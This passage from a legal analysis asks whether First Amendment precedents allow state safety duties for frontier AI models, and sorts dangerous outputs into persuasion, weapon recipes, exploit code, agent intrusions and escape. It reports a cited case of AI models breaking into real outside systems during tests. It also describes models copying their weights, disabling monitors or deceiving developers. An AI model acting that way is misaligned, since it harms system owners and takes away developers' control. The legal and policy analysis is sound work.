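Under this test, a judge does not need to discover what legislators privately wanted. The test also explains why *Johnson* and *O'Brien* came out differently although both men burned something in protest. Its weakness is that the two halves of the question can have different answers. A bomb recipe neither offends nor persuades the person who follows it, who may have wanted a bomb all along, but it would be useless to him if it communicated nothing. A judge who emphasises that the recipe must communicate something will say that the harm depends on expression,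 while one who emphasises how people react to a message might say that the First Amendment is really concerned with persuasion and offence, not with the use of instructions.

### Secondary effects and listeners' reactions

The Supreme Court made this distinction harder to draw in *Renton*, the adult-cinema case, because the "secondary effects" that justified the ordinance depended partly on the films' content. A cinema showing a blank screen would presumably attract no customers, and so no crime. *Renton* therefore allowed some harms to count as unrelated to expression even though they would not have occurred without it.

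The U.S. Supreme Court limited this in *Boos v. Barry* (1988). A 1938 law made it illegal in Washington, D.C., to display a sign within 500 feet of a foreign embassy if the sign tended to bring that country's government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". Protesters wanted to display signs reading "RELEASE SAKHAROV" and "SOLIDARITY" outside the Soviet embassy. The city and the federal government argued that the real concern was a secondary effect, because international law obliged the United States to protect diplomats' dignity.

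O'Connor rejected the argument because diplomats would feel insulted only if they read the signs. She wrote that "listeners' reactions to speech" are not secondary effects. Her examples of effects that might qualify included congestion, blocked entrances and threats to embassy security. She added that the ordinance in *Renton* would have been content-based if the city had been trying to prevent psychological damage to people who watched adult films. The Court repeated the rule about listeners' reactions in *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014).

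Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, agreed that a listener's reaction could not be a secondary effect. But he objected to the whole *Renton* approach, arguing that a law's classification should not depend on whether it is aimed at secondary effects. He considered *Boos* an easy case and expected later ones to be harder.

*Barnes v. Glen Theatre, Inc.* (1991) was a hard case for the U.S. Supreme Court. Indiana banned public nudity, so dancers at the Kitty Kat Lounge in South Bend had to wear pasties and a G-string. Darlene Miller, a dancer there, wanted to perform nude because she thought she would earn more. The Court upheld the ban as applied to her by five votes to four, but the five justices in the majority could not agree on a reason.

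Chief Justice William Rehnquist, with O'Connor and Kennedy, held that Indiana objected to public nudity, not erotic dancing. The state would also stop people from undressing on a beach, where nudity conveys little if anything. Justice Antonin Scalia thought the First Amendment gave no protection against a general law banning conduct unless the government banned it because of what it communicates. He suggested that 60,000 consenting adults undressing together in a stadium would violate Indiana's purpose even if nobody there took offence.

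Justice David Souter relied instead on the crime that the state associated with nude-dancing establishments, such as prostitution and sexual assault. The dissenters objected that dancing could lead to prostitution only by putting ideas into spectators' heads. Souter accepted that a law restricting expression for fear that it will persuade people may well be related to suppressing expression. But he said nobody had shown that the dancing caused crime by persuading spectators. The clubs might attract crowds of men already inclined to commit these crimes, in which case the chain of causation would not "run through the persuasive effect" of the dancing.

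Justice Byron White, writing for the four dissenters, thought a nudity law could serve different purposes in different places. In a park, it protects unwilling onlookers, but everyone watching in a bar has paid to watch, so White concluded that the state must be protecting those customers from the message.

Nine years later, in *City of Erie v. Pap's A.M.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a nearly identical ordinance. The city had declared that it wanted to limit "a recent increase in nude live entertainment", which it blamed for an atmosphere conducive to violence, prostitution and disease. O'Connor, writing for four justices, distinguished the dancing's "primary effects" on the audience from its secondary effects, such as those on public health and safety. She held that the ordinance was aimed at the secondary effects and was therefore unrelated to suppressing expression. Souter,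 writing separately, supplied a fifth vote for that approach but dissented in part.

O'Connor even described the disruption of the draft in *O'Brien* as a secondary effect, which stretches the term a good deal. Burning a draft card harmed the draft system directly, without first influencing what anyone thought, while an "atmosphere conducive to violence" presumably affects how customers behave. She also conceded that requiring pasties and G-strings might not reduce crime very much. Stevens, dissenting in *Erie v. Pap's A.M.*, noted how candidly the ordinance stated that its purpose was to limit a form of entertainment. Legarre and Mitchell, in *Secondary Effects and Public Morality*, count twelve opinions by seven justices in *Barnes*, *Pap's* and a third case about adult businesses, so they are unlikely to provide a precise rule.

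Both sides in an AI case could use these decisions. A state would argue that an epidemic is clearly an effect on public health, which *Pap's* treats as secondary, and that Souter was concerned with *persuasion*, whereas a recipe persuades nobody. A challenger would answer from *Boos* that a secondary effect must have nothing to do with what the speech says. The danger of a pathogen recipe depends on every step being right, while crime near a cinema doesn't depend on the film's plot. The challenger could also point out that *Barnes* and *Pap's* involved sexual entertainment, which the justices openly ranked below political debate. The dancers in those cases could still perform if they wore slightly more, but someone refused a recipe has no comparable alternative. On these cases alone, the challenger seems to have the better argument about recipes.

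### Five dangerous outputs

A dangerous output is text, code or an action that a model produces and that could contribute to severe harm. No court appears to have asked Ely's question about such outputs, so the answers have to come by analogy from cases about draft cards, flags, signs and dancers. Assuming that a model's output receives some First Amendment protection, the most useful question is who must understand what before any harm occurs.

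Political persuasion works only if a voter understands the model's argument and believes it, or is at least moved by it. The same words in a language she couldn't read would have no effect. This concern is very close to the symbolic interest in *Johnson*, where Texas worried about what onlookers would conclude from a burning flag.

AI persuasion may be a real danger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Such evidence could help a state show that its interest is important. It can't show that the interest is unrelated to expression, because it measures how well messages work on the people who receive them. A rule against flooding a legislator's telephone lines with automated calls would be different, since the lines would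 be just as busy if every call were silent, but it would target the volume of calls rather than their persuasiveness.

**Weapon-making instructions** cause harm only if a reader understands them well enough to carry them out. He need not change his mind about anything, but he must still obtain materials, do the work and choose to use the result. A state will emphasise these later acts and say that it wants to prevent the release of a pathogen, which kills people who never saw or reacted to the instructions. The footnote in *Johnson* leaves room for treating violence differently from offence.

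The challenger will reply that the state is restricting this text because of what a reader can learn from it. That sounds like a communication "itself thought to be harmful", and Warren's phrase "in some measure" makes it hard to avoid that conclusion by pointing to the later acts. The dispute is about whether the third requirement concerns all communication or mainly attempts to influence opinion. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) and *Chiles v. Salazar* also bear on that question.

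The answer could change if a machine replaced the reader. A model might send its instructions straight to an automated laboratory, which would make the pathogen without anyone reading them. The text might be identical, but no human understanding would contribute to the harm, and the case would resemble an agent's attack on a computer.

**Working exploit code.** An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in other software to gain access or control. The computer under attack has to run it, but nobody has to understand how it works. Ely's thought experiment gives a fairly clear result here, because an exploit translated into machine code that no human can read works as well as before, whereas a recipe becomes harmless when translated into symbols that no human can read.

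But a person usually asks for the exploit and must understand enough to choose a target and start the program. The same code can teach a security researcher where the flaw is and how to repair it. Courts in the computer code cases have recognised that software can be both functional and expressive. A state could therefore more easily defend a rule that restricted working programs but not written explanations of the flaw. If the rule covered both, a challenger could argue that the state was worried about what people would learn. California largely avoids this problem because its definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

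An AI agent, a model that takes actions with software tools, can itself break into a computer by sending it commands. The computer must process the commands, but no person needs to understand them. The damage happens even if the owner doesn't notice for months. In Ely's terms, the harm would arise even if the commands communicated nothing to anybody.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four such intrusions, in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A programmer might read the name of such a package before installing it, but the package does its damage by running on the machine.

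An agent could also get in by sending an employee a false message and obtaining a password, which would work only if the employee read the message and believed it. The owner's complaint would still be about the intrusion, much as the owner of a stolen flag complains about the theft whatever the thief was trying to say. A law against unauthorised entry applies whether or not the agent used a message to get in.

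**Escape from the developer's control.** A model might copy its own weights to an outside server or switch off the software that monitors it. Either could succeed without anyone receiving a message, even in a data centre with no staff on duty. The developer would still have lost the ability to stop the model, just as the draft board lost O'Brien's card.

Deception complicates this example too. California's law requires a developer to report some cases in which a model deceives it to get around monitoring, and a deception works only if a person or monitoring program accepts it. But the state's interest is in the developer keeping control of the model, and the developer can lose control without being deceived. It would also be odd for a developer to claim that the state was censoring it by asking it to guard against deception by its own model.

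Persuasion is therefore fairly clearly related to expression, while an agent's intrusion and a model's escape are fairly clearly not. Instructions and code are open to dispute for different reasons. People can agree that instructions cause harm only if a reader understands them, yet disagree about whether this is enough to make the harm related to expression. The dispute over code is partly factual, because it depends on how much the user needs to know and on whether the rule covers explanations as well as working programs.

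### One duty that covers all five

Suppose a state required every large developer to test new models for all five dangers and to add safeguards against any the developer found. The state would ask a court to classify the whole duty by its main purpose, as in *Renton*, and would say that purpose was to prevent physical harm. A challenger would quote "in some measure" and argue that the persuasion test makes the whole duty related to the suppression of free expression.

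Neither approach gives sensible results. Under the first, a legislature could attach a rule about persuasive political answers to a large safety statute and have both reviewed under the easier standard. Under the second, a single clause about persuasion would subject a rule on containing models to strict scrutiny, although containment has nothing to do with what anybody reads.

A better approach is to separate the harms and look at the requirement the developer objects to. There is good precedent for this. In *Boos*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban on critical signs but upheld another part of the same law, which let police disperse groups near an embassy. A lower court had narrowed that part to cases where police reasonably believed the embassy's security or peace was threatened. In *Johnson*, the Court asked only which of the state's interests the facts involved, and did not rule on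 every use of the Texas statute. Souter wrote in *Barnes* that preventing crime justified applying the nudity law to the Kitty Kat Lounge, but he doubted that it would justify applying it to a production of *Hair* or *Equus* in an ordinary theatre.

On this approach, a court would review the tests for intrusion and escape under *O'Brien*. It would apply strict scrutiny to the persuasion test and, if that test failed, would ask whether the rest of the duty could operate without it. It would then have to decide the hard questions about instructions and code separately, instead of inferring the answers from the easier examples.

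Some requirements cannot be divided in this way because one measure guards against several harms. For example, a rule might require developers to keep model weights secure because stolen weights could help someone to produce propaganda, recipes or exploits, or to run an agent that attacks computers by itself. The court could then ask whether the noncommunicative harms alone would justify the same requirement, much as it asked in *TikTok v. Garland* whether Congress would have passed the law for its neutral reason alone. For weight security the answer is probably yes, because a state worried only about autonomous attacks would still want the weights protected. A filter that blocks answers about growing pathogens is harder to defend on those grounds, because it would not help to prevent intrusion or escape.

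## Dangerous instructions and advice as speech

The flag and nude-dancing cases leave it unclear whether a rule against weapon-making instructions is related to suppressing expression. But the Supreme Court has twice considered laws as they applied to practical advice, and both times it refused to treat the restriction as an incidental burden on speech. The strongest argument that a duty aimed at harmful instructions fails the third O'Brien requirement rests mostly on those two decisions.

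### Teaching international law to a terrorist group

The Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a federal law that makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support or resources" to a foreign group that the Secretary of State has designated as a terrorist organisation. Much of the support the law covers is physical, such as money, weapons, explosives and lodging. But it also covers "training", "expert advice or assistance", "service" and "personnel", and a person can provide some of these just by talking.

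The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights organisation, and its president, Ralph Fertig, wanted to train members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party, or PKK, to settle disputes peacefully under international law and to petition the United Nations for relief. They also planned to campaign on behalf of Kurds in Turkey. Other plaintiffs had similar plans for the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka. All of them said they wanted to support only lawful, nonviolent activities. But the government had already charged about 150 people under the law, and it had not ruled out prosecuting the plaintiffs.

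Elena Kagan, then the solicitor general, represented the government. It argued that the law was aimed at the plaintiffs' dealings with the two groups and burdened their speech only incidentally, so the *O'Brien* standard applied. It did not argue that the law could pass a stricter test.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six justices, rejected the *O'Brien* argument. He accepted that Congress had not banned "pure political speech", since the plaintiffs could still say anything about the PKK if they acted independently of it. But they wanted to speak *to* the PKK, and whether the law allowed that "depends on what they say". The law would make it a crime to teach the group how to petition the United Nations, but not to give it a talk that conveyed only general knowledge.

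Roberts relied on *Cohen v. California* (1971), in which California had prosecuted a man for disturbing the peace by wearing a jacket with an obscene slogan about the draft. People often disturb the peace by brawling or making noise, but Cohen had only displayed words, so the Court did not apply *O'Brien*. Roberts thought the material-support law was similar because it might generally be aimed at conduct, but the plaintiffs proposed to communicate a message. The three dissenters also thought the speech deserved more protection than *O'Brien* offers, so no justice accepted the government's argument.

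The decision weakens a state's argument for intermediate scrutiny of a rule about dangerous answers. Congress feared violence, and nobody suggested that it disliked international law. According to the government's evidence, the PKK's insurgency had killed more than 22,000 people. California would stress the same two points about SB 53, that it aims to prevent deaths and is not hostile to any idea, but those points did not bring the material-support law within *O'Brien*.

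Roberts looked at what brought the plaintiffs within the law, and did not say that fighting terrorism was itself an interest in suppressing expression. A state could therefore argue that its interest in preventing an epidemic remains unrelated to expression even after this decision. That may be right, but a court following Roberts would still refuse to apply *O'Brien* if the state's law treated two answers differently because of their content.

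### Specific skills and "expert-level assistance"

Congress had narrowed the material-support law in 2004, while the case was in the lower courts. It defined training as teaching designed to impart "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge", and expert advice as advice derived from "scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge". The plaintiffs objected that these were matters of degree, and asked whether a geography course would count as training. Roberts replied that they did not propose to teach geography, and that instruction in resolving disputes through international law clearly conveyed a specific skill.

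SB 53's weapons provision draws a similar line, since it counts only "expert-level assistance" and leaves out public information. A model that explains what anthrax is would convey general knowledge, while one that works out why a user's attempt to grow it failed and tells him what to change would probably be giving expert-level assistance. Someone has to read the two answers to tell them apart, just as a prosecutor would have had to know what Fertig taught.

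Congress made the advice itself a crime, punishable by prison. California's statute, by contrast, uses "expert-level assistance" to define a risk that a developer must assess and plan for, and does not penalise a developer merely because its model gave a dangerous answer. A court would have to extend Roberts's reasoning to cover a duty to plan. It might well do so if the plan had to include blocking such answers, but the extension is less obvious if the developer only has to find out what its model can do.

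Under the federal law, Fertig could have taught the same class to any group that the government had not designated. The recipient hardly matters under California's SB 53, which covers help given to anyone because a developer rarely knows who is asking. California therefore can't easily claim, as the federal government did, that its real target is a relationship with a dangerous group.

SB 53 is narrower in another respect. Unlike SB 53, the material-support definitions contain no exception for public information, so Fertig would presumably have committed a crime even if he had taught from a published textbook. SB 53 addresses weapons of mass destruction, while Fertig wanted to teach peaceful ways of resolving political disputes. These differences should make California's law easier to justify, but it depends just as much on what a model's answer says.

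### Talk therapy in Colorado

States often say that they are regulating an activity that happens to involve words. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado, which in 2019 prohibited licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" on minors. The law covered any treatment intended to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. It expressly allowed counsellors to offer acceptance and support, and to assist someone undergoing gender transition.

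Chiles used only conversation, and she challenged the law as it applied to that. She did not object to its ban on physical treatments, such as electric shocks. Two lower courts held that the law regulated professional conduct and burdened speech only incidentally. They applied rational-basis review, the most lenient standard, and refused to block the law.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for eight justices, reversed. He wrote that a state cannot turn speech into conduct by calling it a "treatment", and that the First Amendment "is no word game". Colorado's law mostly regulated conduct in other cases, but the Court looked at how it applied to Chiles, who only talked with her clients, and treated it as a regulation of speech. The law went further by letting her express one view about a client's identity and forbidding the opposite view. The Court returned the case to the lower courts for more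 demanding review.

Gorsuch said that Colorado had misunderstood the cases on speech that is incidental to conduct. Those cases turn on two questions:

1. Does the law restrict speech only because the speech is integrally related to unlawful conduct?
2. Does the law restrict expressive conduct only for reasons unrelated to its content?

His example for the first question was speech promoting the sale of contraband. His example for the second was an ordinance against outdoor fires, which a city may enforce even against someone burning a flag in protest.

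A rule against weapon-making instructions is very different from the fire ordinance because the state objects to the content of the instructions. The two would be more alike if the model sent the instructions straight to an automated laboratory.

The state has a better argument about unlawful conduct than Colorado had. Gorsuch stressed that what Chiles's clients were trying to do was legal, and Colorado conceded that an unlicensed life coach could give them the same advice. Making a biological weapon, by contrast, is a serious crime, and a recipe that someone follows to make one has about as close a causal connection to that crime as words can have.

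The difficulty is the word "only", because most people who ask a model about pathogens are not planning an attack. A filter might block the same answer for a vaccine researcher, a student and a terrorist. During a test, usually no criminal is involved, because the person asking works for the developer. A challenger would say that the state is restricting the speech because a crime *might* follow, and that a crime might also follow from a great deal of scientific writing.

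Gorsuch left one other route to more lenient review. A state can try to prove with "persuasive" historical evidence that legislatures have long regulated a particular kind of speech, as they have regulated fraud and defamation. Colorado failed, partly because the first state bill to license counsellors apparently passed only in 1976. A state defending a frontier AI law could point to federal controls on nuclear weapons information, which are older than counsellor licensing but began only with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

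### What standard the terrorism case applied

In *Chiles*, the Supreme Court described *Humanitarian Law Project* as a case that "demanded strict-scrutiny review". But Roberts did not use the words "strict scrutiny" in the main text of his opinion in *Humanitarian Law Project*. He quoted the phrase "a more demanding standard" from *Texas v. Johnson* and did not specify exactly how demanding that standard was.

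Justice Breyer, dissenting in 2010, seems to have noticed the gap. He said he would apply strict scrutiny, but argued that the law would fail under any reasonable standard. *Advising Terrorism* (Margulies, 2011) presented the decision as a departure from the strict scrutiny that courts had applied to content-based laws for decades.

The later description will probably prevail. Roberts joined the *Chiles* opinion, and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, also wrote that the Court had subjected the material-support law to strict scrutiny. This makes it difficult for a state to argue that advice about violence has its own, more lenient standard. But it also helps the state, which can cite a modern Supreme Court decision in which a content-based law survived strict scrutiny.

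### Speech that is part of a crime

The idea behind Gorsuch's first question goes back to *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949). A union of ice peddlers in Kansas City picketed a wholesaler to make it stop selling to peddlers outside the union. Agreeing would have broken Missouri's law against restraint of trade, and the Supreme Court held that a state court could forbid the picketing. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court upheld a federal ban on offering or requesting child pornography, because offers to make an illegal deal have no First Amendment protection. It distinguished such offers from abstract advocacy of breaking the law.

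The speakers in those cases were trying to bring about the illegal act. Courts have applied similar reasoning to instructions when the instructor shares the criminal's purpose. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it intended the book to help criminals. Federal law also makes it a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the lesson to further a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans to use it for one.

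The developer of a frontier model ordinarily has no such intention or knowledge. Its model may answer thousands of strangers before any employee reads a conversation. The cases on speech integral to crime would therefore fit a rule about users who announce that they want to kill people. They are a weaker fit for a general duty to block dangerous answers, because a frontier safety law is supposed to work even when users don't reveal their plans.

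A state could respond that a speaker's intent matters when the state wants to punish the speaker, but that a safety duty punishes nobody for an answer. This distinction is reasonable, and no Supreme Court decision appears to rule it out, but *Giboney* and *Williams* do not establish it.

### Viewpoint and the human speaker

The Colorado law in *Chiles* let counsellors take one side of a public argument and punished them for taking the other. A duty to keep a model from helping with nerve gas does not favour one opinion over another, so *Chiles* is not a direct precedent for striking it down. But Gorsuch based the decision on general rules about content-based laws, and those rules also apply to content-based laws that are neutral about viewpoint.

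Gorsuch also wrote about human speakers, describing the "inalienable right of every individual" to decide how to speak and calling the spoken word perhaps the quintessential form of protected speech. A language model is not an individual and has no obvious right of conscience. The developer would have to claim that the outputs express its own choices, or that users have a right to receive them. A court that accepted neither claim would not need to apply *Chiles* to the outputs.

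Kagan agreed with the majority that Colorado's law was viewpoint-based. In a concurrence that Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined, she said that a law based on content but neutral about viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". She wrote that strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, is for laws that create a "realistic possibility that official suppression of ideas is afoot", and that the Court has often applied a less demanding test where that danger is absent. Her recent example was *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), in which the Court declined to apply strict scrutiny to a trademark restriction. The Court also applied only intermediate scrutiny to a law that referred to content in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), a case about age checks for pornography sites.

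This is close to the theory Kagan set out as a professor in 1996, which would tend to support a rule about weapons. But only one other justice joined her concurrence, which concerned what doctors and counsellors say to patients, and she expressly left even that question "for another day". *Humanitarian Law Project* is also a difficulty for her approach, because the Court applied more than intermediate scrutiny to a restriction on training in how to petition the United Nations, even though that restriction was based on topic rather than opinion.

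### Jackson's dissent

Jackson thought that the other eight justices had misunderstood what makes a burden incidental. She agreed that Colorado restricted what Chiles could say, but argued that the state aimed to forbid a harmful medical treatment in every form, and that Chiles happened to deliver it by talking. On her reading, a restriction is incidental when it is a by-product of a legitimate aim, whether or not the regulated person also does something physical, such as surgery.

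She found this rule in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which upheld a requirement that doctors give patients certain information before an abortion, and in a 2018 decision that explained the requirement in *Casey* as a regulation of medical practice. She also noted that medical licensing in America began as early as 1639 and that English common law held doctors liable for negligent treatment before the United States existed.

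Jackson did not deny that Colorado had taken sides, but she thought a state always does so when it sets medical standards, because it has to decide which treatments work. A state may, for example, stop a doctor from encouraging a patient to commit suicide without having to treat the opposite advice the same way. She feared that after *Chiles* a therapist could claim a constitutional right to give cruel or incompetent treatment, as long as it consisted only of words.

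Her account of *Humanitarian Law Project* is the part most relevant to AI. She thought the material-support law raised a real suspicion that the government wanted to stop professionals from expressing support for groups it found distasteful. If Congress had simply prohibited acts of terrorism, she wrote, nobody could have claimed a right to commit them by speaking. A state could likewise say that its AI law aims to prevent contributions to biological attacks, whether as freeze-dried cultures or as advice, and that any effect on advice is a by-product.

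The argument is attractive, but it has two weaknesses as a defence of frontier AI laws. Jackson limited it to what licensed professionals say to patients while treating them, and she relied on medicine's history of regulation, which AI developers do not share. More importantly, eight justices rejected it, so a lower court could not adopt her meaning of "incidental" without disregarding the majority's two questions.

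### Cases about weapons information

The closest precedents are cases in which the government tried to stop people from sharing technical information about weapons. They are more favourable to the state than *Chiles*, but none settles the question.

In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) a federal trial judge issued a preliminary injunction against publication. The judge thought the article could help a country get a bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let just anyone build one in a garage. He compared publishing it to publishing troop movements in wartime.

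The judge treated the injunction as a prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication, and held that the danger was great enough to justify it. He did not apply *O'Brien* or find that the government's interest was unrelated to expression. No appeals court reviewed the ruling. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article later that year. The decision gives some support to restricting weapon designs under a very demanding standard. The case also shows that a restriction achieves little once the information is available elsewhere, which is a good reason for SB 53 to exclude public information.

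*United States v. Chi Mak* (2012) is the best precedent for a state that wants intermediate scrutiny. A jury convicted Chi Mak, an engineer at a defence contractor in California, of offences that included trying to export technical data on naval technology to China without a licence. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the convictions. It held that the export rules were content-neutral because their purpose was to protect national security, not to oppose anything the data expressed. California would make nearly the same argument about pathogens. The export rules even exempted information in the public domain.

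*Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) has weakened that reasoning. The Ninth Circuit focused mainly on the government's purpose, while *Reed* requires a court to look first at whether a law's text draws distinctions by what people say. Rules about "technical data" on weapons seem to single out a topic. *Reed* did not mention export controls or overrule *Chi Mak*, whose result might survive under a stricter standard. But a court today would need to explain better why the export rules are content-neutral, and also why technical data about submarines differs from the "specialized knowledge" in *Humanitarian Law Project*.

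Judges disagreed about this in *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016). Defense Distributed had posted computer files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer, and it sued after the State Department told it to take them down while officials decided whether it needed an export licence. The trial judge ruled about seven weeks after *Reed* but still held that the export rules were content-neutral, because the government was not regulating the files for their message. He refused to block the rules while the case continued.

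The Fifth Circuit affirmed that refusal by two votes to one, but the majority did not decide the First Amendment question. It held that the public interest in national defence outweighed the harm to the company in the meantime. Judge Edith Jones dissented, arguing that the rules were content-based as applied to files posted on the internet, and probably unconstitutional. The parties settled in 2018, so the appeals court never chose between her view and the trial judge's. The files also control a printer when it runs them, so the decisions on encryption and copyright code are relevant too.

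A state can therefore cite one appeals court decision, *Chi Mak*, for the view that a restriction on weapons information is unrelated to suppressing expression. But *Chi Mak* came before *Reed* and *Chiles*, so relying on it alone would now be risky.

### How a duty could survive strict scrutiny

*Chiles* repeats that content-based laws rarely pass strict scrutiny. The material-support law still passed the more demanding review in *Humanitarian Law Project*, even though the speech in that case was much more political than a pathogen recipe and much less directly connected to any weapon.

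The Supreme Court noted that everyone, including the plaintiffs, agreed that fighting terrorism was "an urgent objective of the highest order". They disagreed about whether banning training in peaceful activities would serve it. Roberts gave three general reasons why it could. Support for a group's lawful work frees its other resources for violence. It also makes the group look more legitimate, which helps it recruit and raise money. And it strains relations with allies such as Turkey, which was fighting the PKK. He added that the PKK could use skills in peaceful negotiation to buy time and prepare new attacks.

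Breyer found this unconvincing. Money given to a hospital can pay for bombs, but he did not see an obvious way that a lesson on petitioning the United Nations could. He said the government had produced no convincing evidence for its claim about such teaching. Roberts replied that the law was preventive, and that the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before acting. He relied on Congress's findings and a State Department official's affidavit.

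A state's causal argument about weapons would be simpler than the one Roberts accepted about the PKK. Detailed help with a pathogen can contribute directly to an attack, so the state would not need a theory about freed resources or legitimacy. Strict scrutiny would also let the state say openly that it fears what a reader would learn, whereas *O'Brien* requires it to show that its interest does not depend on what the instructions communicate, which leads to some strained descriptions. Roberts was likewise free to consider the PKK's legitimacy, even though that depended on what other people would think of the group.

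But a state could not expect the same deference. Roberts deferred to Congress and the executive branch because the case involved national security and foreign affairs, where he thought judges lacked competence. State legislators have no special competence in those areas either. He added that he was not suggesting Congress could extend the same ban to domestic organisations, or ban independent speech that happened to benefit terrorists. An answer to an anonymous user in Ohio looks more like those cases than like training the PKK. California or New York would need solid evidence of its own, such as experiments comparing what people can do with and without a model.

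Careful drafting also helped the material-support law. Roberts noted that it applied to a limited number of designated groups, that Congress had defined its vaguer terms, and that it exempted medicine and religious materials. Most importantly, it did not restrict independent advocacy. SB 53 has some comparable limits. It covers only extreme harms, excludes public information, and lets developers choose their own safeguards. Its revenue threshold is harder to defend, since a smaller company's model could give the same answer. Roberts wrote, in rejecting the plaintiffs' separate freedom of association claim, that Congress need not ban support to "every group or none at all". A state could cite that point, though it would carry less weight in a free speech claim.

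A duty to test a model still lets the developer release it, while a duty to block certain answers restricts some speech by the developer and its users. A blocking rule would be easiest to defend if it covered only a short list of weapons, applied to practical instructions and not to history or policy, and let biologists with a legitimate need obtain fuller answers. The state would still have to show that the model adds something to what a determined person could learn elsewhere.

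## The argument that safety duties regulate what a model does

The best argument for a state defending a frontier AI law is that the law regulates a machine, which would let the state avoid arguing about instructions. A testing duty requires developers to measure what a model can do, much as a crash test measures how well a car protects its passengers. A model that can break into a power company's computers is dangerous whatever ideas its sentences contain. On this view, the state's interest is in the model's capabilities, and any burden on expression is incidental.

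*Humanitarian Law Project* and *Chiles* do not fully answer this argument, because the speakers and listeners in those cases were all people. Software is a closer comparison, since people can read it and computers can run it. Since the 1990s, federal courts have been deciding when the government may restrict a program because of what it does.

### Encryption code and export licences

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption, because it thought that if the software spread abroad, American intelligence agencies would find foreign communications harder to read.

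Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* printed the source code for several encryption methods. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. Philip Karn wanted to export this code, and in March 1994 the State Department told him that its export rules did not cover the book. It then classified a diskette containing the same source code as a "defense article", which put it on the same list as tanks and radar systems.

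In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld that decision. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment protected the source code. He applied *O'Brien* because the government was worried about foreign targets encoding their messages, not about what the code expressed. Karn objected that the code was already available abroad, and that the diskette could not encrypt anything until someone added further instructions and compiled the program into a form a computer can run. Richey thought neither point affected whether the rule was content-neutral. He also refused to second-guess the President's judgement about national security. The licensing rules changed while Karn was appealing, and the appeals court sent the case back without endorsing Richey's reasoning.

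For a state, the most useful part of the case is how the government treated the book. It let Karn export every line of the code on paper, which is good evidence that it did not object to the information. SB 53's exclusion for public information looks similar, but it depends on whether the information is already public, whereas the export rules distinguished text for human readers from files for computers. A recipe that no one has published falls within California's definition even if only a person could use it.

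The Ninth Circuit reasoned the other way in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a program that turned a one-way hash function into an encryption system. (A one-way hash function converts data into a short code that is hard to reverse.) The government controlled exports of encryption but not of hash functions, and Bernstein wanted partly to show that this distinction was absurd. The government told him that he needed a licence to publish his source code, for the same reason it gave in Karn's case.

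Bernstein won by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued, much as a state would about AI, that it was targeting the code's power to control a computer, not the ideas in it. Fletcher pointed out that a computer cannot run source code until someone compiles it. More importantly, she rejected the idea that "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" could cancel constitutional protection. She added in a footnote that if function were decisive, the Supreme Court should have begun by asking whether the burning draft card kept O'Brien warm. She also wrote that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not let the government license speech.

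The court's holding was narrower than this reasoning. The court struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint because officials had unlimited discretion, faced no deadline once an application reached the President, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. It did not decide whether the rules were content-based. All three judges agreed that the government's purpose was irrelevant to the prior restraint question. A good purpose might therefore not save a law that let officials approve or reject new models as they pleased, but none of the three state laws does this.

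Judge Thomas Nelson, dissenting, thought encryption source code was a tool for building an encryption machine. He said academics might discuss it, but most people who obtained it simply wanted to keep their messages secret. Judge Myron Bright, who joined Fletcher's opinion, said he recognised the validity of Nelson's view.

Within five months, the Ninth Circuit granted a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew Fletcher's opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back in April 2000. In July 2003 the trial judge ruled that Bernstein lacked standing to challenge the new rules because they did not threaten him enough for him to sue. The 1999 opinion is therefore not binding precedent, though lawyers still cite it for the slogan that code is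 speech.

Writers also sometimes overstate *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* in the government's favor. Judge Fletcher expressed no opinion on whether object code, the compiled form that a computer runs, is speech, because Snuffle, the encryption program at issue, did not involve any. Yet Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that the Ninth Circuit rejected the idea that object code is speech.

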